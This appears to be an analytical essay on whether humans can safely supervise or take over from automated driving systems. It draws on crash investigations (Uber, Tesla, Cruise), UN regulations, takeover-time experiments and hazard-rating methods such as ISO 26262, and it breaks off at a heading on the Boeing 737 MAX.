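The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

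Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. Uber relied on the driver most during this second, but the car didn't warn the driver that it had predicted a collision. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

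The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Three weeks of training and the company's good intentions had not made her reliably attentive. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the company had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award.

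The NTSB also criticised Uber's safeguards. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared interference between the radars, and the brake controller could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

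Uber had also stopped using a second employee in each car. A tablet had simplified the monitoring task, but removing the second employee left the other with more to do and nobody to notice if she stopped watching. The cameras recorded drivers' behaviour, but managers rarely reviewed the footage, and nothing monitored attention in real time. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, added real-time monitoring and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

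### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, gives ordinary car owners a job similar to the one Uber's driver did as a paid employee on a familiar route. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after several Teslas had struck vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

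In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on driver attention and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and they could easily reverse that part.

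The status of that second investigation is unclear from public reporting. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) counted five open federal investigations into Tesla in late April, including ones into late crash reports, door handles and traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable supervised system. It did not mention the Autopilot recall among those it described, but that doesn't prove that NHTSA has closed the matter. The agency has clearly shifted its attention to the newer system. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

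### What sensors can tell about a driver

The oldest common form of driver monitoring uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car alerts the driver to hold or nudge the wheel. This method is cheap but measures attention very indirectly. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message, and some owners have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

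Torque sensing can also miss a driver who is holding the wheel properly, because a still hand applies little force. In a 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Too much force can switch Autopilot off. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver describes doing this by accident while trying to get the system to detect their hands. Another forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and the system beeped and then disengaged.

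Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive steering wheel, which detects a resting hand even if the driver applies no force. It still cannot detect where the driver is looking.

A gaze camera estimates where a driver is looking from the direction of the eyes or, failing that, the head. It can identify a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone. But dark glasses, glare or an unusual seating position can hide the eyes. In the 2018 simulator study *Adaptive automation*, the tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes and had more trouble with some people than with others. A manufacturer therefore has to test the camera on a wide range of drivers, because it can work badly for one group even when the average detection rate is high.

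No current camera can directly detect whether the driver understands the scene. A daydreaming driver may look straight ahead, and the 21 drivers who crashed in the Victor experiments also looked straight ahead.

### The warning sequence in UN Regulation No. 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2024) sets approval rules for Level 2 systems. Its original text requires a system to monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. According to the introduction, monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

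Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away triggers a sequence of warnings. The table gives the latest times the regulation allows and how far a car travels in each at 120 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
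| 13 s | Tell the driver to take unassisted control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the vehicle to a safe stop | 600 m |

The sequence for hands is slower. The first request comes after five seconds without hands on the wheel, or up to ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows within ten seconds, and the safe stop begins no more than ten seconds after that.

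A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds. This rule alone would let a driver read for four seconds, look up briefly and start again. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away. They can choose the method, such as requiring a longer look at the road. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. If prolonged inattention leads to more than one emergency stop, the system must stay unavailable until the car is next started.

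The regulation does not cover experimental vehicles like Uber's, but its timings can be applied to the Tempe crash. The safety driver's last look down lasted about five seconds, so the first request could have come as late as one second before impact, when she was already looking up. Earlier in the trip she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, which would have triggered the whole sequence and started a safe stop. A good rule on repeated glances would also have detected her behaviour in the last three minutes. The regulation's ban on suppressing emergency braking while the assistance system is active might have helped more than any of these warnings.

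A later series of amendments, already adopted, lets approved systems operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel and start some manoeuvres themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations (*UN R171*, 2024). By November 2025, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a further supplement that adds guidance for exchanging information about incidents and remedies.

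In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a second series of amendments to a vote in June. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety deficiencies, and the chair of the working party invited countries to submit data. Neither reply answered China's question. Dropping hands-on requests may do little harm if holding the wheel doesn't speed up a driver's response, but regulators should have data from the road before they extend a design that relies so heavily on monitoring the driver's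 gaze.

### Is supervision workable?

Monitoring clearly changes what drivers do. Reminders worked in the Victor experiments, and in the IIHS study only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated beyond the first reminder. Long glances away are especially dangerous, and a good camera system can interrupt them. Supporters of monitoring can also cite the Tempe crash, where an attentive driver would probably have had time to act and the company had made little effort to keep its driver attentive.

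But drivers also adapt to monitoring. IIHS researchers found that people learned the timing of the reminders and fitted their distractions around them. IIHS also reported in 2024 that it found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president compared it to a convenience feature such as heated seats. Crash rates are hard to compare because cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking too, and their owners may drive on different roads. Still, a large safety benefit should have been easier to find.

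Even perfect monitoring would not solve the problem of expectations. Suppose a car fails to brake for a stationary obstacle once every 100,000 km, and supervising drivers fail to prevent the crash 28% of the time, as in the Victor experiments. The car would then crash about once every 360,000 km. Drivers could fail much less often when hazards appear gradually, or more often after months of faultless driving. But if their failure rate is close to 28%, supervision reduces these crashes by a factor of less than four, which is modest for a safeguard that the whole design depends on.

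de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology think people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation, and suggest reversing the roles. In their design, the person drives and the automation takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. The car does not announce that the backup is active, so that drivers are less likely to rely on it. The team compared versions of this idea with ordinary supervised automation in a simulator study with 91 participants.

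Reversing the roles answers much of Bainbridge's argument, because the driver keeps practising and knows what is happening on the road. But it also removes the convenience that leads people to buy partial automation, and drivers might eventually learn that the car rescues them when they look away. A manufacturer that still wants to sell hands-free supervision can measure how quickly drivers look back at the road after a warning and use the result in its safety case. It can't assume that they will then brake, so it needs separate protection, such as independent emergency braking, for drivers who look at a hazard and do nothing.

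## Handing control back, or stopping without a human

At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car requests a takeover. The safety argument therefore depends on whether someone who has not been following the traffic can start driving within a few seconds, rather than on sustained attention. A Level 4 car must be safe even if no one takes over, so its safety depends on how and where it stops.

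### The steps of a takeover

At the roadworks, the chime sounds while the person in the driver's seat is answering an email on a tablet. They have to notice the chime, look up, and work out that the lane ahead is closed and which lane markings now apply. They have to put the tablet down, grip the wheel, decide whether to brake or change lane, and act, then stabilise the car at a sensible speed in the right lane. Some steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while reading the road.

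As with driver monitoring at Level 2, the car's sensors can detect a glance, a grip on the wheel or a press on the pedals, but not whether the driver has understood the scene.

Most experiments measure "takeover time", which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A driver who wrenches the wheel in panic can therefore have a short takeover time without having good control, which comes later. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. They were not necessarily in danger throughout, but it is optimistic for a designer to assume that drivers have regained full control when they first touch the wheel.

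### What the experiments found

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h and analysed data from 28 of them. The researchers told the drivers that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task on a tablet. At the takeover request, the car in front swerved away to reveal crashed vehicles. Fifteen drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and 13 had seven.

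Drivers given five seconds to take over braked after an average of 2.06 seconds (standard deviation 0.34) and steered after 2.27 (0.66). Those given seven seconds braked after 3.10 (0.66) and steered after 3.65 (1.33). On average, the drivers given seven seconds used at least half of the extra two seconds before acting.

The manoeuvres were worse than the times suggest. The strongest acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared in the five-second group and 5.7 in the seven-second group, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for drivers who had been driving manually all along. Most drivers who changed lane after a takeover did not look over their shoulder. The researchers had left the next lane empty, but on a real motorway there might have been a car in the blind spot.

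Drivers take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator in non-urgent conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. They also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which the average takeover time was 2.96 seconds and the average warning was 6.37 seconds.

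The largest synthesis is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72. Comparing conditions within the same studies, the team found that:

- holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average;
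- drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over;
- a sound or vibration cut the time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request, although few studies tested this;
- drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer.

Zhang and colleagues explain the last result by distinguishing drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over, so a longer takeover time can be a good sign.

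In their systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang et al. (2025) credit the 2019 meta-analysis with showing that longer warnings also improve performance. This overstates its findings, because Zhang and colleagues measured only time and listed the lack of data on quality as a limitation. A smaller review of 11 studies that they summarise and the harsh manoeuvres in the BMW simulator do support the claim about quality. The claim is probably right, but it rests on much less evidence than the 129 studies in the meta-analysis.

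All these drivers received either a request or a visible reason to act. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes an experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers took longer to regain control, and the car left its lane more often, when they had been doing a separate task on a screen near the gear lever than when they had only been watching the road. A Level 3 driver would also receive no warning if a fault or an attacker blocked the request to take over.

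### Why the average driver is the wrong target

A five-second warning may be too short even though the average is 2.72 seconds, because the people who crash will mostly be the slow ones, and an average contains little information about them. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the population, because reaction times have a long tail.

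The published averages may also be too low. If a driver never reacted, researchers had no takeover time to record, so the averages leave out the worst performances. Many participants took over several times in one session, and practice made them faster. The BMW employees had an average age of about 28 and waited only about 14 minutes for the request, whereas a car owner might go months without one. Simulators may instead make the averages too high, because people may hurry less when they know they can't get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so nobody can say with confidence how far these biases cancel out.

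The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that accompanies the 2.72-second average describes how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much drivers differed from one another, so a designer can't use it to work out how many drivers will be late. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a general safe warning time.

### Working out a time budget

A designer who wants to know how many drivers will respond too late needs a distribution for individual drivers. Takeover times have a long right tail, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. The share of drivers who have not acted by time T is

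share late = 1 − Φ( ln(T/m) / σ )

where m is the median time, σ is the spread on the logarithmic scale and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.

The table uses two versions. For a visible obstacle, m is 3.43 seconds and σ is 0.35, which reproduces the mean and standard deviation of the first steering input in the seven-second BMW group. For a request with no obvious urgency, m is 6 seconds, close to Eriksson and Stanton's result for people who had been reading. Here σ is 0.5, an assumption roughly in line with the range observed in that study.

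| Time allowed | Distance at 120 km/h | Late, visible obstacle | Late, no obvious urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | 14% | 64% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 2% | 38% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 0.1% | 15% |

Many of the 15% of drivers in the last column saw no reason to hurry, so the figure doesn't show that they were incapable of acting within ten seconds. But a driver who misses the reason for a request may also fail to hurry when they should. The 14% is probably too high for an imminent collision, because drivers with only five seconds acted sooner.

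The 0.1% is also uncertain. It comes from the tail of a curve based on at most 13 drivers, too few to measure something that happens to one driver in a thousand. A σ of 0.58 would also be consistent with such a small sample, and it would raise the share of drivers who are late at ten seconds to about 3%.

These figures cover only the driver's first action. If the driver needs another three seconds to complete the manoeuvre, a seven-second budget leaves four seconds to start it, and about a third of drivers in the visible-obstacle version would start too late.

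The car also has to detect the closed lane from far enough away. Suppose it does so at 250 metres. At a constant 120 km/h, it would reach the cones in 7.5 seconds. If it starts slowing gently, at 2 metres per second squared, when it sounds the chime, it covers only 233 metres in ten seconds and slows to 48 km/h. Slowing early gives the driver more time and makes a mistake less severe, so it helps drivers who are slow to respond more than a louder chime would.

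### Handover under UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without the driver watching. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

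The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The table shows what happens if the driver ignores one at 120 km/h. It assumes the car holds its speed for ten seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use.

| Time since the request | What the system does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with sound, vibration or both | 0 m |
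| 4 s at the latest | Intensifies the request and adds vibration | 133 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre with hazard lights on | 333 m |
| About 18 s | Comes to a standstill | 472 m |

For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before it gets there, which in this example means at least 472 metres away. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. In the meantime, the car must keep driving and be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane. A driver who is slow to take over should therefore cause an unplanned stop, not a crash. If a fleet issues 100,000 non-urgent requests a year and 15% of drivers take longer than ten seconds, up to 15,000 requests could end in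 such a stop.

The argument is weaker when the car itself is failing. After an ordinary fault, the car must request a takeover immediately and keep driving. After a severe one, such as the loss of an essential control unit, it may start the stopping manoeuvre at once. Under the regulation, the system may then be unable to meet its requirements, but it is still expected to aim for a safe handover. The human may therefore have less than ten seconds to take over when a takeover is most needed.

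The car has to monitor the driver to reduce the chance that nobody is available to take over. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it can't, it warns the driver, and requests a takeover if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds.

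Under these limits, if a driver shows two signs of availability and then falls asleep, the car might take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 and request a takeover for ten. It could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or more than 1.8 km at 120 km/h, before it starts to stop. This delay is tolerable while the automation works, but the driver is not an effective backup for a fault that occurs during that time. Someone who is awake but absorbed in a film would also pass the checks, because they establish only that a person could respond, not how quickly.

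The rules are stricter about the moment when the driver takes over. During a takeover request, a hand on the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Built-in screens must stop showing films or games as soon as the car issues the request. The car can't do this to a handheld tablet, which the meta-analysis found to be one of the larger causes of delay.

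### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN regulation covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that apply UN regulations approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also has parties outside that system, such as the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), all parties are expected to start incorporating the text into national law, but can give notice that they are unable to.

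The rules cover how the system interacts with its users, including the fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over on request. Drafts from spring 2026 include a check that the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have the official guidance divide this area into zones for the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. A user might need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation.

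That flexibility makes sense because a driver resuming control in an empty lane needs to see the road ahead, while one who must merge at the roadworks also needs the mirrors. But looking at the instrument display is almost no evidence that the driver has seen the cones, so a manufacturer that counts it should have to show that drivers who look there perform well.

Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulation No. 157 sets four-second and ten-second limits that an inspector can check. A manufacturer can use a safety case to justify timings that suit its vehicle, but it needs good data on slow drivers, which the published experiments mostly lack.

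The new 2026 texts also use the term "mitigated risk condition" where SAE and the European Commission use "minimal risk condition". Regulation No. 157 uses "minimum risk manoeuvre" for the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The practical meaning is similar, but "mitigated" is more accurate because it implies only that stopping reduces the risk, while "minimal" suggests that no safer outcome was possible.

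### Mode confusion

A handover can also fail because the driver is wrong about what the car is doing. Many Level 3 cars also offer Level 2 assistance, and the two can feel identical to the driver because the car steers and keeps its distance in both. A driver who wrongly thinks Level 3 is active, an error psychologists call mode confusion, may look away when the car needs supervision.

In 1992, for example, an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots were trained professionals, and the display did show the mode.

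Under Regulation No. 157, when a driver switches off automated lane keeping, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that still steers or manages speed. Otherwise, the driver might take over, feel the car steering and let go again. The car may gradually withdraw some steering support while the driver readjusts, and emergency braking must stay available. The car must also show the active mode with a clear visual signal near the driver's line of sight, such as a light on the steering wheel rim.

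These measures don't help a driver who misunderstands the mode from the start. A simple way to prevent this misunderstanding is to offer fewer modes or make them feel different, for example by requiring hands on the wheel at Level 2 but not at Level 3. In usability tests, testers should ask drivers at random moments who is responsible for watching the road, because a driver can use every button correctly and still be wrong about this.

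### Level 3 cars on the market

Few people have owned a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 in Japan from 2021, for use in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in 2024. In December 2025, China approved two models for use on designated roads, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h.

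In January 2026, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class because of modest demand and high costs.

The speed limits make handovers much easier. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and then needs 35 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The total is less than half the distance needed at 120 km/h. Traffic behind is also likely to be slow. But drivers probably benefit most from being able to read on long, fast journeys, when a late takeover is most dangerous. These early cars therefore provide little evidence about handovers at the 130 km/h that the regulation now permits.

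### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. A following driver at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 143 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the driver cannot stop in time. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better, but moving there is also risky, particularly if the automation has misjudged the situation that made it stop.

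An automated vehicle's attempt to reach a safe stop can make a crash worse, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before stopping again, with her underneath.

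The car should have stayed still in this case, although pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Nobody was in the car to check, and remote staff could not intervene in time. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

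A design should therefore treat the stopping manoeuvre as a driving task with its own hazards. After any suspected contact with a person, the car should by default remain stationary until someone has established that it can move safely. This will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but the delay is far less serious than dragging someone. A related rule in Regulation No. 157 requires a lane keeping system to respond, for instance by stopping, to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise.

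A regulator may never hear about some unsafe stops. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) commented that the draft UN rules required a report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place. Under such a rule, a stop on a level crossing could count as a successful fallback. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place or require reports of conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop.

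### Vehicles without manual controls

Some vehicles now have no place for a human driver. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that on 30 July US regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could start charging, but had already been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In June, NHTSA proposed a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July.

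Removing the controls prevents late takeovers and driver confusion. It also means the manufacturer must show in its safety case that the vehicle can handle every fault by itself, because it can't assign the difficult ones to a passenger. For a robotaxi, whose passengers may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive, removing the controls is more realistic than keeping a steering wheel and relying on someone to use it.

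If a driverless vehicle stops in a bad place, such as in front of a fire station, nobody can climb in and drive it away, so clearing the road depends on the automation, remote help or a tow truck. ABC News notes that robotaxis have stopped in the middle of the road and interfered with emergency crews. A sound design would at least let a firefighter release the brakes and push or tow the vehicle without help from the company.

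Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains more broadly that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, responded to such worries by pointing to the agency's investigations and recalls. Investigations and recalls deal with problems after they appear on the road, but a vehicle with no manual controls needs convincing evidence that it is safe before it carries paying passengers.

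## Rating safety hazards when the human is part of the protection

A manufacturer has to decide how reliable a car's electronics must be long before it can observe how drivers handle the finished car. Under ISO 26262, that decision depends partly on a forecast of what people will do when something breaks. If the forecast overestimates how well drivers will respond, the manufacturer builds the car to a lower standard than the hazard requires.

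### The ISO 26262 procedure

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts by defining the function, for example lane centring on a car that travels at up to 120 km/h, including its camera, controller and steering motor. The analysts list how it could malfunction: it might steer too much, steer the wrong way, steer when switched off, or not steer at all. They then combine each malfunction with driving situations, because a sudden pull to the left is a nuisance in an empty car park but may kill someone if the car is beside a lorry. Each combination is a "hazardous event", which the team rates for severity, exposure and controllability.

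Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 ("controllable in general") to C3 ("difficult or impossible to control"). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. As a guide, C1 means at least 99% of people would avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

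The team then reads the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a matrix. This is the part for S3:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that a carmaker's normal development process is enough. For S3 and E4, changing only the assumption about the driver moves the result from B to D.

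Finally, the team writes a safety goal, such as "lane centring shall not steer the car out of its lane". The goal takes the highest ASIL among the hazards it addresses. Monkhouse (2022) points out in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* that ASIL measures risk during the hazard analysis but afterwards sets how rigorous the design work must be. At ASIL D, the usual target is for random hardware faults to breach the goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, which is ten times stricter than at B or C. At most 1% of the relevant hardware failure rate may come from faults that could breach the goal directly, compared with 10% at B. The demands on software development and testing also rise with the ASIL.

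### What changes when the driver looks away

Suppose a fault accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared. If the car starts 0.9 metres from the lane marking, it crosses the line after 1.9 seconds. What the driver is doing changes the controllability rating, but not the ratings for severity (S3) or exposure (E4).

| Driver's role | Plausible rating | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and can easily overpower the motor | C1 | B |
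| Hands off, watching the road | C2, if tests support it | C |
| Reading, as Level 3 allows | C3 | D |

In the BMW simulator study, drivers who had been busy with a tablet took an average of 2.27 seconds to start steering, even though they had been asked to take over. If a car drifted without warning while its driver was reading, it would cross the lane line before the driver began to steer. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that from Level 3 upwards, controllability will usually rise to C3. Allowing drivers to read therefore requires more hardware and development effort from the manufacturer, even if most owners keep watching the road.

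The C2 in the middle row could easily be too generous. In the Victor experiments, 28% of supervising drivers hit an object they were looking at. Even the low end of the plausible range, 19%, is almost twice the failure rate that C2 permits. The experiments involved an obstacle rather than a steering fault, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason not to give any hazard C2 merely because the driver's eyes are on the road.

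Many ratings are based on less evidence than this. Monkhouse describes how specialists combine their knowledge of a feature with their experience of vehicle handling, and defends the practice for an industry whose products changed slowly and whose controls had hardly changed in a century. A European project also found that desk-based ratings matched vehicle simulations for the hazards it examined. Neither point does much to justify rating a hands-free feature this way when few drivers have used it.

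Teams can test controllability with ordinary drivers, but small tests give weak evidence. ISO 26262 accepts 20 valid trials without a failure as a rationale for C2. That result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers would cope, which is below the C2 threshold of 90%. At the same confidence, it takes 29 trials without a failure to support 90% and about 299 to support the 99% required for C1. A designer who wants to claim C1 for an unfamiliar feature would therefore do better to change the feature, for instance by fitting a weaker steering motor.

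Controllability can be a useful design target. In Monkhouse's example, an engine controller must not exceed the driver's requested acceleration by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. The car then gains at most about 5 km/h before a monitor limits the engine, and an attentive driver can lift off the accelerator or brake.

### The matching judgement for machinery

Machinery engineers make a similar forecast when they estimate whether a person could avoid harm. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 has branches for the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, and the possibility of avoiding harm. P1 means that a person can avoid it under certain conditions, and P2 means that they hardly can. For a serious injury and frequent exposure, P1 leads to performance level d and P2 to level e, the highest, which permits one-tenth the rate of dangerous failures. IEC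 62061 instead scores avoidance from 1 (likely) to 5 (impossible).

A robot arm that moves slowly towards a trained worker with room to step back might justify P1. The same arm at full speed, or with the worker between it and a wall, calls for P2. An integrator can therefore change the rating by moving a fence, even if the robot stays the same. Before choosing protective measures, the analyst should also rate the hazard for the person least able to get away, such as a cleaner who has never seen the arm move.

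### How much credit a human response can earn

Human reliability analysis tries to replace "the operator will respond" with a probability. HEART, a method from the 1980s, starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it for conditions that make errors likelier. For a fairly simple task that someone performs rapidly or with scant attention, the basic rate is 0.09. Shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and the analyst judges what proportion p of that effect applies:

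error probability = 0.09 × (1 + 10p)

If the analyst sets p at 0.1, the result is 0.18, and if p is 0.4, the result is 0.45. Both values of p are defensible for a driver who must brake unexpectedly, so the method makes the assumptions visible but doesn't establish which result is correct.

In *Three laws good*, Cook, Simpson and colleagues, who work on naval systems at BAE Systems, argue that such techniques support only very weak claims that a person will succeed when needed. They also argue that cost creates the kind of leftover tasks Bainbridge described. Proving that software can steer a vessel with any combination of failed control surfaces is expensive, so developers leave those cases to the operator. The operator's share may then be dismissed in the safety case as a tiny fraction of operating time, although it contains the most difficult moments.

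Layer of protection analysis, used in the process industries, counts the safeguards between a fault and an accident. By convention, it normally credits an operator's response to an ordinary alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that the response fails at least one time in ten. For the response to count, the operator must have a clear alarm, a written procedure and enough time, often ten minutes or more.

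By comparison, C1 assumes that 99% of drivers avoid harm within a few seconds. That figure is easier to justify for a driver who is already driving, because braking is a practised reflex, whereas a plant operator may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Someone who has been reading or supervising is more like the plant operator, so a claim that they fail less than one time in ten needs evidence from people in that state.

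Process engineers also refuse credit for an alarm that relies on the sensor or controller that has failed. For example, suppose that drivers fail to prevent a crash in 10% of cases with a warning and 90% without one. If the warning always works, drivers reduce crashes tenfold. If one fault in five also silences the warning, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, and the reduction is less than fourfold. Training drivers to respond better to warnings would have a limited effect, because most of the remaining crashes happen without one.

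### The Boeing 737 MAX

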